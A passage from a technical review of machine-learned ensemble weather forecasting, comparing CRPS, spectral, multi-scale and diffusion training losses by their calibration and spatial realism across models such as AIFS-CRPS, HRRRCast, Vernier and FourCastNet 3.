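The shifts and the jumps are connected because the network forecasts six hours at a time, with one noise vector affecting all the places and hours in that block. If a vector makes the station temperatures too warm, it does so everywhere for six hours, and the new vector for the next block may make them too cold. In an example that started on 1 July 2026, large changes appeared all over the map between hours 12 and 13, where two blocks meet.

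Rasp and colleagues attribute the flaws to the loss, which they say lets the model "cheat" on covariance, the way values at different places and times vary together. Producing the right covariance uses some of the network's capacity, but the loss does not directly reward it, so training can make it worse in exchange for slightly better values at single points.

For example, suppose the temperature at every station should have a spread of 1 °C, and each member departs from the centre by a shared global shift with a variance of 0.25 plus a local part with a variance of 0.75. The total variance at each station is 1, so the expected CRPS there is as good as that of a perfect ensemble. If the real forecast errors are independent across about 100 regions of the world, the global average should have a spread of 0.1 °C, but this ensemble gives it 0.51 °C, about five times too much. Each shift is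 typically 0.5 °C, and consecutive blocks have independent shifts, so a member's temperature typically jumps by about 0.7 °C worldwide from one block to the next.

The gridded hourly forecasts of surface variables have no noticeable jumps, possibly because the network forecasts most gridded variables as changes from its latest input and feeds each block's result into the next. This means rollout training indirectly favours coherent maps, as it does in FGN. Station forecasts never become input, so the network forecasts each block without the previous block's station values, and the team trained the station output with the rest of the network frozen. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

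For rain and cloud, the team reduced the global shift by adding a CRPS term to the loss for the global average of each variable, with 0.3 times the variable's usual weight. This removed the shift for some variables without a change to the noise vector, which supports the view that the loss is at least part of the cause. The team left the term out for station forecasts because it made the hexagonal patterns worse.

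### Why the median looks cleaner, and what to do with one member

The median and quantiles are largely free of these flaws because they depend on the distribution at one place and hour, which the loss trains. The shifts also differ between members, so they mostly cancel. With 64 independent members and a typical shift of 0.5 °C, the ensemble mean shifts by about 0.06 °C.

Averaging the members removes the hexagons less completely because the mesh is in the same place in every member. They remain visible in the ensemble mean of the rain forecasts but are weaker in the median. One likely reason is that a few members with false rain along the mesh raise the mean but barely affect the median. Over Antarctica, even the quantiles of the station forecasts are unreliable because the model has few observations to learn from.

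Someone reading a single member of the station forecast could easily mistake a sudden temperature drop at hour 13 for a cold front when it comes from a change of noise vector. Picking the member that best matches the first few hours of observations does not help much, because part of the match may come from that member's global shift, which the network replaces at the next step. For the temperature at one place, the median is a better central forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give a range. The gridded forecasts are better for seeing how one possible weather pattern develops over time.

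An electricity company may need the total heating demand of a continent, or the chance that temperatures fall by 2 °C within an hour. These depend on how values vary together, so the company can't get them from separate quantiles and has to calculate them for each member, then look at the distribution of the results. Global shifts would make the total demand look too uncertain, and the jumps would make sudden falls look too likely at the boundaries between blocks. The evidence that members can be used this way is better for rain. Rasp and colleagues scored six-hour rainfall after taking averages and maxima over areas of different sizes, and found no systematic loss of skill as the areas grew. They report no such test for the station temperatures, where the shifts and jumps are strongest.

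## ECMWF's 2026 loss experiments: noise at small scales

A network trained on a CRPS that scores each grid point separately tends to put too much variation into the smallest features of its maps, so a single member can look noisy even when the ensemble scores well. At ECMWF, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*) compared twelve training losses by how realistic the resulting maps were. Every loss that took the size of features into account produced more realistic maps than the pointwise CRPS, and the weight given to small features mattered at least as much as the type of score. Realistic maps don't guarantee a calibrated ensemble, though, and some models that produce them still have the wrong spread.

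### Two metres of noise

Any map is a sum of waves, from ones that span the globe to ones a few grid points long. A power spectrum shows how much of the map's variance comes from each wavelength. Meteorologists label the waves by total wavenumber, roughly the number that fit around the Earth, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to about 400 km. A blurred forecast has less power at short wavelengths than the analysis, and a noisy one has more.

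Noise shows up most in smooth fields. The height of the 500 hPa surface varies by hundreds of metres over thousands of kilometres but very little over 100 km, so even slight noise adds a large excess of variance at short wavelengths. If the members of a five-day forecast have the correct spread of 40 m and the network adds independent noise of 2 m at every grid point, the variance rises from 1,600 to 1,604 m². The expected fair CRPS gets worse by less than one part in a million, so training barely penalises the noise.

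The noise is obvious on a map. A 2 m error moves a contour line by 10 km where the height changes by 100 m over 500 km, and by 100 km where it changes by only 10 m over that distance. The errors are worse for quantities that depend on slopes. Outside the tropics, the wind at 500 hPa is roughly proportional to the slope of that pressure surface, so independent 2 m errors at points 30 km apart imply false winds of about 9 m/s.

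### Computing each change from a smoothed map

AIFS-CRPS forecasts the change over six hours and adds it to an existing state. To move a storm, the network must produce a change that adds the storm at its new position and exactly cancels it at the old one. Slight errors leave remnants, which become part of the next input. If each step left independent remnants of the same size and nothing removed them, the accumulated remnants would typically be nearly eight times as large after the 60 steps of a 15-day forecast as after the first step.

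Lang and colleagues saw such growth in their first tests of AIFS-CRPS. The contour lines of 500 hPa height became wiggly at long lead times, and the spectra showed an excess that began at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones. Their fix, reference-field truncation, adds the change to a smoothed copy of the current state:

next state = smooth(current state) + f(current state),

where f is the network. The smoothing interpolates the state to a grid of about 2.5° and back, which removes small features and any remnants among them. The network still receives the full state as input, but it has to produce every small feature of the next map itself.

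With truncation, the contours in a 300-hour forecast were smooth. The spectra, averaged over 12 starting dates and eight members, still had slightly too much power at small scales, but they hardly changed with lead time. Truncation stops noise from accumulating, but the loss still has almost no penalty for noise within a single step.

### Scoring bands, waves and neighbours

One way to change the loss is to split each map into bands by feature size. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) smooth the map to get a coarse band, then subtract the smoothed map from the original to get a fine band. They apply the almost fair CRPS to each band separately and add the results. Using more smoothing filters gives more bands.

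ECMWF shows the effect with sine waves whose starting positions are random. At any one point, such waves have the same distribution of values whatever their wavelength, so the pointwise fair CRPS gave eight-member ensembles of long and short waves the same score. A three-band version of the score rated the ensemble with the correct wavelength best.

In the example with 2 m of noise, suppose the real uncertainty in the fine band has a standard deviation of 1 m. The noise raises the members' standard deviation there to 2.2 m and the band's expected fair CRPS by 23%. That increase is only 0.13 m, while the coarse band's score is about 23 m, so the total loss rises by 0.6%, which is far more than before but still small. Multiplying the fine band's score by 40 would make the two bands count equally and bring the increase in total loss to 11%.

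Another approach is to score the waves that make up a map. A mathematical transform turns the map into a list of coefficients, one for each wave. Each coefficient has a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). The spectral magnitude CRPS compares only the magnitudes, so a member whose waves have the right strength but the wrong positions gets a perfect score. The spectral energy score treats each coefficient as a point on a plane and compares distances between points, so it penalises errors in both strength and position.

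The energy score can also treat a whole map as a single vector with one value per grid point. It has the same form as the CRPS, but replaces the distance between two temperatures with the distance between two maps, which is the square root of their average squared difference. This global energy score is strictly proper for the whole map.

In practice that guarantee is weak. When there are many independent patterns of uncertainty, the typical distance between two maps depends almost entirely on the total variance and barely on how it is divided among the patterns. Suppose the real uncertainty consists of 100 independent patterns of equal size, and an ensemble has the right total variance but puts it all into 50 of them. Its expected energy score is only about 0.1% worse than a perfect ensemble's.

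The graph energy score applies the energy score to each grid point together with its nearest neighbours, because scoring smaller groups of points gives more weight to errors in the pattern. It can't detect false links between distant places, so Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield add the global energy score at a tenth of the weight, which makes the combination strictly proper.

The remaining scores use differences between neighbouring points. The edge CRPS scores each difference separately, and the graph edge energy score scores all the differences around a point together. The graph variogram score compares the sizes of the differences regardless of sign. In the noise example, if the real difference between two neighbours is uncertain by 1 m, the noise raises the members' spread in that difference to 3 m, and the expected CRPS of the difference is 47% too high. A map that is 5 degrees too warm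 everywhere has the right differences, so these scores must be combined with one that measures the values themselves.

| Score | What it compares | Strictly proper for a whole map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise CRPS | The value at each point | No |
| Multi-scale CRPS | Each band's value at each point | No |
| Spectral magnitude CRPS | The strength of each wave | No |
| Spectral energy score | The strength and position of each wave, one wave at a time | No |
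| Global energy score | The whole map at once | Yes |
| Graph energy score | Each point with its neighbours | Only with the global energy score added |
| Edge and variogram scores | Differences between neighbours | No |

All of these scores are at least proper, so the true distribution always achieves the best expected score. The "No" entries mean that some wrong distributions can achieve it too.

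### Equal skill and different spectra

Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel tested a two-band loss in the finer version of AIFS-CRPS. Starting from a network that had finished the first training stage, they used the new loss for the later stages, with a smoothing filter about eight grid spacings wide. In eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019, the CRPS curves of the old and new versions were nearly identical. The scores used a 1.5° grid, which can't represent waves shorter than about 330 km, so they were insensitive to the finest noise. The two-band version's spectra had less excess power, most clearly in 500 hPa height, although some remained at the smallest scales.

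The 2026 study repeated the comparison with more losses. In its first part, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield trained AIFS-CRPS networks with a 1° grid on ERA5 for 1979 to 2020, using the almost fair CRPS, the global energy score, or the graph energy score with its global addition as the loss. They then compared eight-member forecasts for 2022.

Outside the tropics, skill did not differ noticeably between the losses. In the tropics, the graph energy score did somewhat better than the others and the global energy score somewhat worse. The ranking was the same when either energy score replaced the CRPS for evaluation. ECMWF's forecast skill therefore doesn't depend specifically on training with the pointwise CRPS.

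The second part compared twelve losses on smaller networks with shorter training. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield subtracted the starting state from each forecast and compared the spectra of these differences with those of the same differences in ERA5. Subtracting the starting state keeps its realistic detail from hiding faults in what the forecast has changed. They averaged over 84 starting dates in 2022 and looked at height, south-north wind and temperature at 500 hPa.

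| Loss | Small-scale variation |
|---|---|
| Pointwise CRPS; global energy score | Poorly constrained |
| Spectral scores with equal weights | Better, but less so than with the multi-scale losses |
| Spectral scores with weights for each band and variable | Similar to the multi-scale losses |
| Multi-scale losses | Much more realistic |

The poor result for the global energy score fits the calculation with 100 patterns. Strict propriety helps little when the penalty for a wrong pattern is tiny. The effect of the weights fits the example of the 2 m noise. A plain spectral term adds up errors in absolute units, and the shortest waves in the height field are so weak that errors in them barely affect the total. The multi-scale losses already gave separate weights to the small scales of height and sea-level pressure. Weighting the spectral scores in a similar way closed most of the gap.

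The edge CRPS and the spectral magnitude CRPS did slightly better than the other scale-aware losses for most variables. Height remained the hardest field to get right. Some losses overcorrected, producing forecasts with less small-scale variation than ERA5 at early lead times.

The study's limits cast more doubt on its ranking of the losses than on its main finding. The researchers used rough, order-of-magnitude estimates for the weights and didn't tune them, so a loss may have done better only because its weights happened to suit it. Larger networks and longer training might reduce the noise from the pointwise CRPS, and finer grids might change the ranking. The comparison of twelve losses covered only spectra, so it would not show whether a loss improved realism but reduced accuracy. Neither part of the study compared the ensembles' spread with their error.

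### Evidence from other models

Google researchers combined a pointwise and a spectral score before ECMWF did. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes their model, NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. They trained its ensemble version with two members, on a CRPS at grid points plus a CRPS on the wave coefficients below a cutoff wavenumber. Its spread-skill ratio was about 1 for 2020, and its members stayed sharp at long lead times. But NeuralGCM also filters out short waves at every step and uses spatially correlated noise, so its results don't show how much the spectral term contributed.

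NVIDIA's ATLAS model uses the spectral magnitude CRPS. Kossaifi and colleagues justify it by saying that CRPS-trained models have too little power at short wavelengths, the opposite of ECMWF's problem. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't report a version of ATLAS without the term. The disagreement may come from the design of the networks. ATLAS makes its random forecast on a 1° grid, and a separate network without noise adds the finer detail. That network was trained to minimise absolute error, which favours smooth output.

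The Norwegian Meteorological Institute tested the remedy at much higher resolution. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, describe Bris, a global model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic region and a 31 km grid elsewhere. They compared three versions with MEPS, the physics-based ensemble that supplied the Nordic training data:

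- The version trained on squared error blurred rain showers and had too little power at short wavelengths.
- The version trained on the pointwise CRPS placed showers better but surrounded them with noise, and its excess power was strongest below about 10 km.
- The version with an added spectral energy score came closest to MEPS, though some noise remained.

Of the last two versions, only the one with the spectral term went through rollout training on the Nordic grid, and that training may also have made its maps more coherent.

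Raising the weight of the spectral term from 0.1 to 0.5 worsened the CRPS, particularly for temperature near the ground. Nordhagen and colleagues warn that with too much weight on this term, a network may learn to keep patterns realistic by copying the starting state instead of forecasting how the weather develops.

The cleanest test comes from ACE2.5-ERA5, a weather and climate model from the Allen Institute for AI with a 1° grid and a daily time step. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026, *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*) trained it with weights of 0.9 on the fair CRPS and 0.1 on the spectral energy score, and also trained a version without the spectral term.

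That version had excess small-scale power in its rain forecasts and visibly noisy maps of 500 hPa height. The noise also affected much larger scales. In ten-year simulations, its average near-surface temperature had a typical error of 0.94 K, against 0.20 K for the full model, and its error in average rainfall was nearly twice the full model's. These simulations feed the output of each step into the next thousands of times, so errors that hardly affect a one-day score can distort the simulated climate.

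The spectral term also improved the spread, raising the spread-skill ratio at day 5 from 0.89–0.93 to 0.97–1.00. Without the term, the ratio fell as low as 0.75 by day 15.

### Realistic members without calibrated spread

Realistic maps and correct spread do not always come together in versions of ACE2.5. McGibbon and colleagues trained one version with the same loss but 800 million weights instead of 46 million, and its spread-skill ratio was only 0.69 to 0.88 in the first five days, probably because it overfitted the training data. A version with a six-hour time step kept more realistic rain patterns than the daily one but had too much spread.

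| Model | Small-scale power in a member | Spread compared with error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.5, pointwise CRPS only | Too much | Too little (0.89 to 0.93 at day 5) |
| ACE2.5, with the spectral term | 86% of ERA5's, for rain | About right (0.97 to 1.00 at day 5) |
| ACE2.5, six-hour version | 94% of ERA5's, for rain | Too much (1.02 to 1.09 at day 5) |
| Bris, with the spectral term | Close to MEPS | Too little |
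| AIFS-CRPS, with truncation | Slightly too much, for 500 hPa height | Too much outside the tropics |

Bris is the clearest example of an ensemble with a good CRPS but too little spread. Against 254 Norwegian weather stations, its 30-member ensemble had a CRPS 13% better than that of MEPS for temperature and 10% better for sea-level pressure, but it had less spread than MEPS for all four surface variables tested. Some shortfall is expected, because all members start from the same unperturbed analysis and station measurements include local effects that no member represents. But Nordhagen and colleagues found too little spread even on the training data, and they attribute part of the problem to overfitting.

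Models trained without a CRPS can also differ more in realism than in accuracy. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares three such losses and reports that the models differed much more in their spectra than in their scores at points and over neighbourhoods. The model trained on squared error was generally too smooth, but its rain forecasts also contained noise, with excess power at wavelengths that match the network's internal mesh.

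A forecaster can't judge calibration by looking at one member, because an ensemble with noisy members may still give good probabilities at each town, and realistic members may come from an ensemble that is badly overconfident. The noise matters when a user calculates something from each member's spatial pattern, such as the slope of a pressure field or the sharpness of a front.

A realistic member of a calibrated ensemble does not make a good single forecast either. At day 5, one member of ACE2.5 had a typical error of 63 m in 500 hPa height, against 40 m for its blurrier deterministic predecessor. McGibbon and colleagues show that this gap is not a defect. In a calibrated ensemble of M members, a member's typical error should be √(2M/(M + 1)) times that of the ensemble mean. For nine members this ratio is 1.34, and the measured ratio was between 1.33 and 1.35 for every variable.

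## HRRRCast: a diffusion ensemble against a CRPS-trained one

Researchers at NOAA, the American weather agency, have tried diffusion and CRPS training on the same forecasting task. The CRPS-trained ensemble had a spread much closer to its error than the diffusion ensemble did, which suggests that the loss helps calibration. The two models may have differed in more than their loss, though, and both had too little spread for rain and storms. The team kept the diffusion model mainly because they expect it to produce more realistic storms.

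HRRRCast imitates the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model that covers the contiguous United States on a 3 km grid. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues trained it on HRRR data from October 2016 to June 2025 (*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, 2026). HRRRCast takes the large-scale weather from GFS, NOAA's global model, and runs every hour. It has produced 18 members per forecast since July 2026.

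### How diffusion training works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (Yang, Briant and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for GenCast. In training, random noise of varying strength is added to the real weather at the time being forecast, and the network learns to recover the clean map from the noisy one and the preceding weather. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, which takes GenCast 39 passes through the network for each 12-hour step. Different starting noise gives a different member. The training loss compares one cleaned map with one real map, usually by squared error, so it has no term for the distance between members.

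The network still learns the spread, but indirectly. Suppose a town's possible temperatures have a spread s of 2 °C around 15 °C, and training adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 2 °C. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the clean value is

15 + s²/(s² + σ²) × (noisy value − 15),

which lies halfway between 15 °C and the noisy value. A network that moves only 39% of the way is behaving as if s were 1.6 °C. If it makes the matching mistake at every noise strength, its finished members will have a spread of 1.6 °C, or 80% of what they should have. The loss at this noise strength is then about 5% above its minimum, so training does penalise the mistake. A perfectly trained diffusion model would be calibrated, as a perfectly trained CRPS model would be. The practical difference is that CRPS training scores finished members, often after several forecast steps, while diffusion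 training scores single acts of noise removal.

### What the comparison held constant

Carpenter and colleagues trained the second model without diffusion, following FGN's method but with the almost fair CRPS as the loss. They compared the ratio of spread to error in ten-member ensembles from the two models. The CRPS-trained ensemble's ratio was closer to 1 for most variables and at most lead times, while the diffusion ensemble had too little spread throughout. The paper mentions no correction for ensemble size, and without one a perfectly calibrated ten-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.95.

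Both models had the same ensemble size and were scored with the same measure. The paper doesn't report whether the networks had the same architecture and number of weights, or whether they trained on the same data for the same time. A larger or less overfitted network could account for some of the difference.

To improve storm forecasts, HRRRCast's loss gives the most intense rain and radar echoes up to three times the weight of ordinary cases. Weighted squared error is lowest at a weighted average, so if an intense storm has a 10% chance and counts three times, the network learns a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The weights can therefore improve the detection of storms while distorting their probabilities. In tuning tests, a maximum weight of three kept the distribution of radar echoes much closer to the reference than a maximum of five. The paper doesn't say whether the CRPS-trained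 model used these weights.

HRRRCast's members all start from the same state, and diffusion noise alone produced too little variety among them, so the developers shift the GFS input in time for every member except member 0. The shift begins after 12 hours and grows by an hour every 12 hours. Member 0 receives the unshifted input but is still a random draw.

### Heavy rain

Both ensembles had too little spread for hourly rain and for radar reflectivity, an indicator of storm intensity. These variables matter most for HRRRCast's purpose. More than 90% of its training samples are low-intensity cases, so a wrong spread in the few intense storms adds little to the average loss, whether that loss is squared error or the CRPS.

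Carpenter and colleagues also compared HRRRCast with HREF, an operational ensemble of several physics-based models, on three-hour rainfall from 27 July to 9 October 2026. HREF's spread was larger than its error at every lead time, while HRRRCast's was far smaller than its error. HRRRCast still had the better CRPS, helped by a 9% smaller error. This is possible because the CRPS penalises a wrong spread only lightly.

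HREF's probabilities were more reliable than HRRRCast's for at least 0.6 mm of rain, but less reliable for at least 25 mm. At the lower threshold, HREF's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, while HRRRCast was overconfident when it gave probabilities of 50% or 75%. At the higher threshold, at least 25 mm fell about 39% of the time when HRRRCast gave its highest probabilities, and 16% of the time when HREF did. HREF forecast too much rain on average and HRRRCast too little, which may explain part of this reversal.

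### Why the team kept diffusion

Carpenter and colleagues give two reasons for keeping diffusion. It preserves sharper, more coherent storms, which matter for warnings, and a CRPS term is hard to add to diffusion training because that training works on denoised samples rather than full forecasts.

They report no measurements of storm structure for the CRPS-trained model, so the first reason rests on the general behaviour of diffusion models. HRRRCast also breaks storms into too many pieces, which makes them too small. The team outlined areas of intense radar echo (40 dBZ or more) in single forecasts and kept those of at least 144 km². After the first few hours, HRRRCast's areas were on average only about half to three-quarters as large as the observed ones. HRRR made them a third to a half too large, although HRRRCast placed storms more accurately. The team attributes HRRRCast's fault mainly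 to the one-hour time step and to training on HRRR analyses instead of radar, and a change of loss alone would fix neither.

The second obstacle may be easier to get around. Yang and colleagues trained a new network to imitate GenCast in a single pass. Their training loss combined an energy score, which treats GenCast's forecasts as the outcomes, with the error of the new network's ensemble mean against the real weather. This method stayed closer to GenCast's calibration than two other ways of compressing GenCast, which left too little spread. The test was small, with 25-member forecasts from 12 starting dates in 2022 on a 1° grid.

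### Vernier: three losses at weather stations

Another comparison points the same way as HRRRCast's and comes with more figures. Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, turn HRRR's 3 km forecasts into 100 m maps of temperature, dew point and wind, learning only from weather stations. Their 64-member ensemble pools two networks trained with the fair CRPS and, for the wind vector, the fair energy score. They compared it with two models trained on other losses:

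- A version of CorrDiff uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into a forecast in many steps.
- ConvCNP uses the log-likelihood, which rewards a high probability for the value that occurred.

The table gives results for stations and months that none of the models trained on. The last column is the correlation between the differences single members predict and the observed differences, for stations up to 3 km apart.

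| Model and loss | Spread-skill ratio: wind speed, temperature, dew point | Fair CRPS for temperature | Correlation for single members: wind speed, temperature, dew point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernier, CRPS and energy score | 0.89, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.91 °C | 0.41, 0.45, 0.35 |
| CorrDiff, flow matching | 0.55, 0.65, 0.62 | 1.00 °C | 0.33, 0.30, 0.15 |
| ConvCNP, log-likelihood | 0.88, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96 °C | 0.24, 0.17, 0.09 |

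CorrDiff's low ratios can't be attributed to its loss alone. It had the same inputs as Vernier and corrected the same physics-based first guess, but its network was smaller and of a different type. Flow matching also needs a target at every point on the map, and stations cover only about 0.02% of the points. Shah and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that the first guess was exactly right there, which may have reduced the spread.

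ConvCNP shows that good calibration at single places doesn't require the CRPS. Like the CRPS, its log-likelihood loss scores the forecast probabilities directly, and its ratios for temperature and dew point were closer to 1 than Vernier's. But its members were noisy and reproduced little of the contrast between neighbouring stations.

Calibration also weakened away from the training data. When the team retrained the models without stations in the Great Plains and tested them there, Vernier's ratio for temperature was 0.85.

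### A better CRPS with less spread

After testing further versions of one of Vernier's two networks, Shah and colleagues conclude that a lower fair CRPS tends to come with a lower spread-skill ratio. The wind speed results, which use a separate set of stations and 64 members in every ensemble, give this some support.

| Version | Fair CRPS (m/s) | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 0.600 | 0.787 |
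| Each wind component scored separately | 0.605 | 0.803 |
| Extra loss term for speeds above 1.6 m/s | 0.597 | 0.784 |
| Terrain and land-surface data combined with the noise | 0.599 | 0.771 |
| No penalty on fine-scale wind patterns | 0.585 | 0.825 |
| Pooled with the second network | 0.595 | 0.804 |

Among the first four versions, the one with the worst CRPS has the best ratio, but the evidence for a general trade-off is weak. Repeating the reference training from different random starts changed the CRPS by about 0.001 and the ratio by about 0.005, and only the version that scores wind components separately differed from the reference by more than that on both measures. For dew point, the same three changes made both measures worse.

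The ensembles in the last two rows do better on both measures, as expected from pooling. Removing the penalty on fine-scale patterns improves the scores at stations, but the network then copies features such as field boundaries into its wind maps. In ACE2.5, by contrast, a spectral term improved both the spread and the maps.

### When the wind falls outside all 64 members

Shah and colleagues also drew rank histograms, in which a calibrated 64-member ensemble would have 1.5% of observations in each slot. The histograms for temperature, dew point and the two wind components were nearly flat, with slightly raised ends. Observed wind speed exceeded every member in 2.6% of hours. Someone who treated the strongest member as the worst case would therefore see a stronger wind about once in 38 hours, compared with once in 65 for a calibrated ensemble.

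At the low end, the observed wind speed was below every member in 11.6% of hours. Nearly a third of the observed speeds were under 0.5 m/s, and a member's speed is that low only if both of its wind components are close to zero. A station that reports exactly zero will almost always fall below the whole ensemble. More spread in the components would help with strong winds but make the calm hours worse, because it would raise the members' typical speed. The wind-speed ratio of 0.89 suggests only that the ensemble has too little spread, and doesn't show this difference between calm and strong winds.

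### Noise in GenCast's members

Diffusion members can have unrealistic detail too. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, covers a year of GenCast forecasts for 2021. The researchers measured how much of the wind's kinetic energy lies at each wavelength at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. As the forecast ran on, the smallest scales lost energy in the physics-based models but gained it in GenCast. Below about 400 km, GenCast's spectrum levelled off into a plateau typical of white noise, which has no spatial pattern.

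The researchers then split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. The two parts became equally strong at these scales, as they would in random noise. On maps of how sharply the energy changes from place to place, the physics-based models showed thin filaments along the jet stream, while GenCast showed a texture like television static.

Kim suspects that noise from the diffusion process remains in the forecast. That can't be the whole explanation, because the study found the same plateau in AIFS ENS, which uses no diffusion. Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in NeuralGCM's CRPS-trained ensemble. At the first step, the differences between its members had an almost flat spectrum below about 400 km, which they attribute to the way the model adds noise.

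*MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, gives a more favourable picture of GenCast. GenCast's spectra closely matched those of ERA5 at all lead times, with the smallest errors of the models compared. Some energy built up near the grid scale, more at 500 and 850 hPa than at the surface, so the noise may be worse higher up, where Kim and Yoon looked.

### Choosing a loss

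For probabilities at single places, the evidence favours a loss that scores the forecast distribution directly, whether the CRPS or the log-likelihood. It doesn't show that diffusion prevents calibration, since GenCast's ratios were only slightly further from 1 than FGN's. It also doesn't settle which loss produces better storms. Testing that would require training the same network on the same data with each loss, then comparing the size and shape of storms in the members as well as the spread. Until then, a forecaster of heavy rain has reason to check either kind of model's probabilities against past events before relying on them.

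## FourCastNet 3: scoring one member as a deterministic forecast

FourCastNet 3 is a CRPS-trained ensemble from NVIDIA whose developers also offer a single member as a deterministic forecast. They fix the random seed, which makes the run repeatable, but the member is still a random draw. The forecast is sharp, and its error is smaller than that of a single run from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. However, even in a perfect ensemble, a member's typical error is 41% larger than the error of the ensemble mean, and a model can lower its members' error simply by having too little spread. One member is therefore useful for checking whether a model's maps look like real weather, but its error is a poor measure of how good the model's forecasts are.

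### Eight random maps

AIFS-CRPS draws independent random numbers at every grid point, and FGN draws one short list for the whole globe. FourCastNet 3 (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) instead takes in eight random maps at each six-hour step, so its noise already has a spatial pattern when it enters the network. Values on the finest map are correlated over about 50 km, and this distance doubles from one map to the next, up to about 6,400 km. At each step, the previous values of each map are multiplied by 0.37 and fresh noise is added, so a map's correlation with its state a day earlier is only about 2%. The method comes from a 2009 ECMWF report on the random changes that physics-based ensembles make to their models.

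The network has 711 million weights and uses convolutions, which compute each point's new value from a weighted sum of surrounding points. Eight of its ten main blocks use only a local neighbourhood, and the other two cover the globe. All ten receive the random maps as extra input. To limit small-scale noise, the loss combines the usual CRPS at each point with a CRPS on the strength and position of each wave in the map.

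Bonev and colleagues began training with 16 members and the ordinary CRPS because the fair version sometimes made early training unstable. With 16 members, the ordinary score favours a spread about 11% too small. They then switched to the fair CRPS, first with two members and one-day rollouts, then with four members and two-day rollouts.

In that last stage the members came in mirrored pairs, with one using the other's noise multiplied by −1. Bonev and colleagues report that this improved performance, but the fair CRPS assumes that members are independent, and paired members are not. If the network responded linearly to the noise, the two members of a pair would lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre. They would straddle the outcome more often than independent members do, and with two such pairs, the spread that minimises the fair CRPS would be 36% too large. The stage was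 short and used a low learning rate, so its effect on the finished model was probably much smaller.

### Too much spread on the first day, then too little

The test covers 50-member forecasts started every 12 hours throughout 2020, with all members starting from the same unperturbed ERA5 state. FourCastNet 3 had a better CRPS than the IFS ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. Its spread-skill ratios were near 1, but the ensemble had slightly too much spread for about the first 24 hours, then too little until about 200 hours, after which the ratio gradually approached 1.

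The rank histograms show the same sequence. They are domed at six hours and U-shaped from 24 hours, then flatten towards the ideal of one case in 51 per slot. (The paper's text calls both shapes "concave", which is evidently a mistake for the U shape.) The histograms for temperature and geopotential tilt slightly, which suggests a small bias.

Bonev and colleagues suggest that the missing spread comes from the unperturbed starting states and that bred vectors might supply it. That is possible, but FGN's noise alone largely accounts for starting-state error, and added perturbations could count that error twice, as probably happened in AIFS ENS. Training may be a better explanation, because the loss never scored the spread beyond 48 hours and the final stage used only five years of data, which makes overfitting more likely. The mirrored pairs could explain the excess spread on the first day,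 when the response to noise is closest to linear.

The noise accounts only for the starting-state error present in the network's training. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) started 16-member FourCastNet 3 forecasts from their own analysis, which a network builds directly from observations. For 500 hPa geopotential, this analysis differed from ERA5 about twice as much as ECMWF's operational analysis did. The forecasts lost up to 12 to 18 hours of lead time relative to forecasts started from ERA5, but their spread did not change. For example, if a less accurate starting state raises the early error by 20% without changing the spread, a spread-to-error ratio of 1 falls to 0.83.

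Bonev and colleagues found GenCast mostly over-dispersed and think the different training objectives explain the contrast. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), which introduces the Mosaic model, reports ratios of 1.03 to 1.24 for GenCast, 0.89 to 0.97 for FGN and 0.83 to 0.95 for Mosaic, which support the observation. The explanation is less certain because HRRRCast, also a diffusion model, produced an ensemble with too little spread.

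### What a fixed seed changes

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, so two runs with the same seed and initial state give the same forecast. Bonev and colleagues argue that a member made with a fixed seed is much sharper than the output of networks trained on squared error, and should therefore be compared with a physics-based run, which is also sharp. Averaged over 2020, the FourCastNet 3 member had a smaller root-mean-square error than a single forecast from the IFS ensemble. They concede that the member is at a disadvantage at long lead times, when blurry forecasts score better.

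Fixing the seed does not move the forecast to the centre of the ensemble, because on average every seed's noise pushes a forecast equally far from it. The choice of seed has nothing to do with the weather, so the member is as random as the control member of AIFS ENS.

Using one seed for every forecast may even do slight harm. The first step of every run would then have the same noise over France, which could turn part of a random error into a systematic one. A fixed seed is more useful for experiments, because when a developer runs the model from two starting states with the same noise, the forecasts differ only because of the starting states.

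### The error of one draw

Let e be the typical error of the ensemble mean and s the spread of the members around it. A member's departure from the mean is independent of the mean's own error, so in a large ensemble the squares add:

(error of one member)² = e² + s².

In a perfect ensemble, the spread s equals the ensemble mean's error e. If both are 1, a single member has a root-mean-square error of √2, or about 1.41, while the ensemble mean has an error of 1, as does a blurred deterministic model that has perfectly learned the average outcome. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace this factor of √2 to a 1974 paper by the meteorologist C. E. Leith and report substantial confusion about it in the literature on neural models.

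For absolute errors, the factor is exactly 2 when the comparison is with the ensemble's CRPS. Take any starting state. In a perfect ensemble, a member X, another member X′ and the outcome Y are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average distance from member to outcome equals the average distance between members:

E|X − Y| = E|X − X′|.

Substituting this into the formula for the CRPS gives

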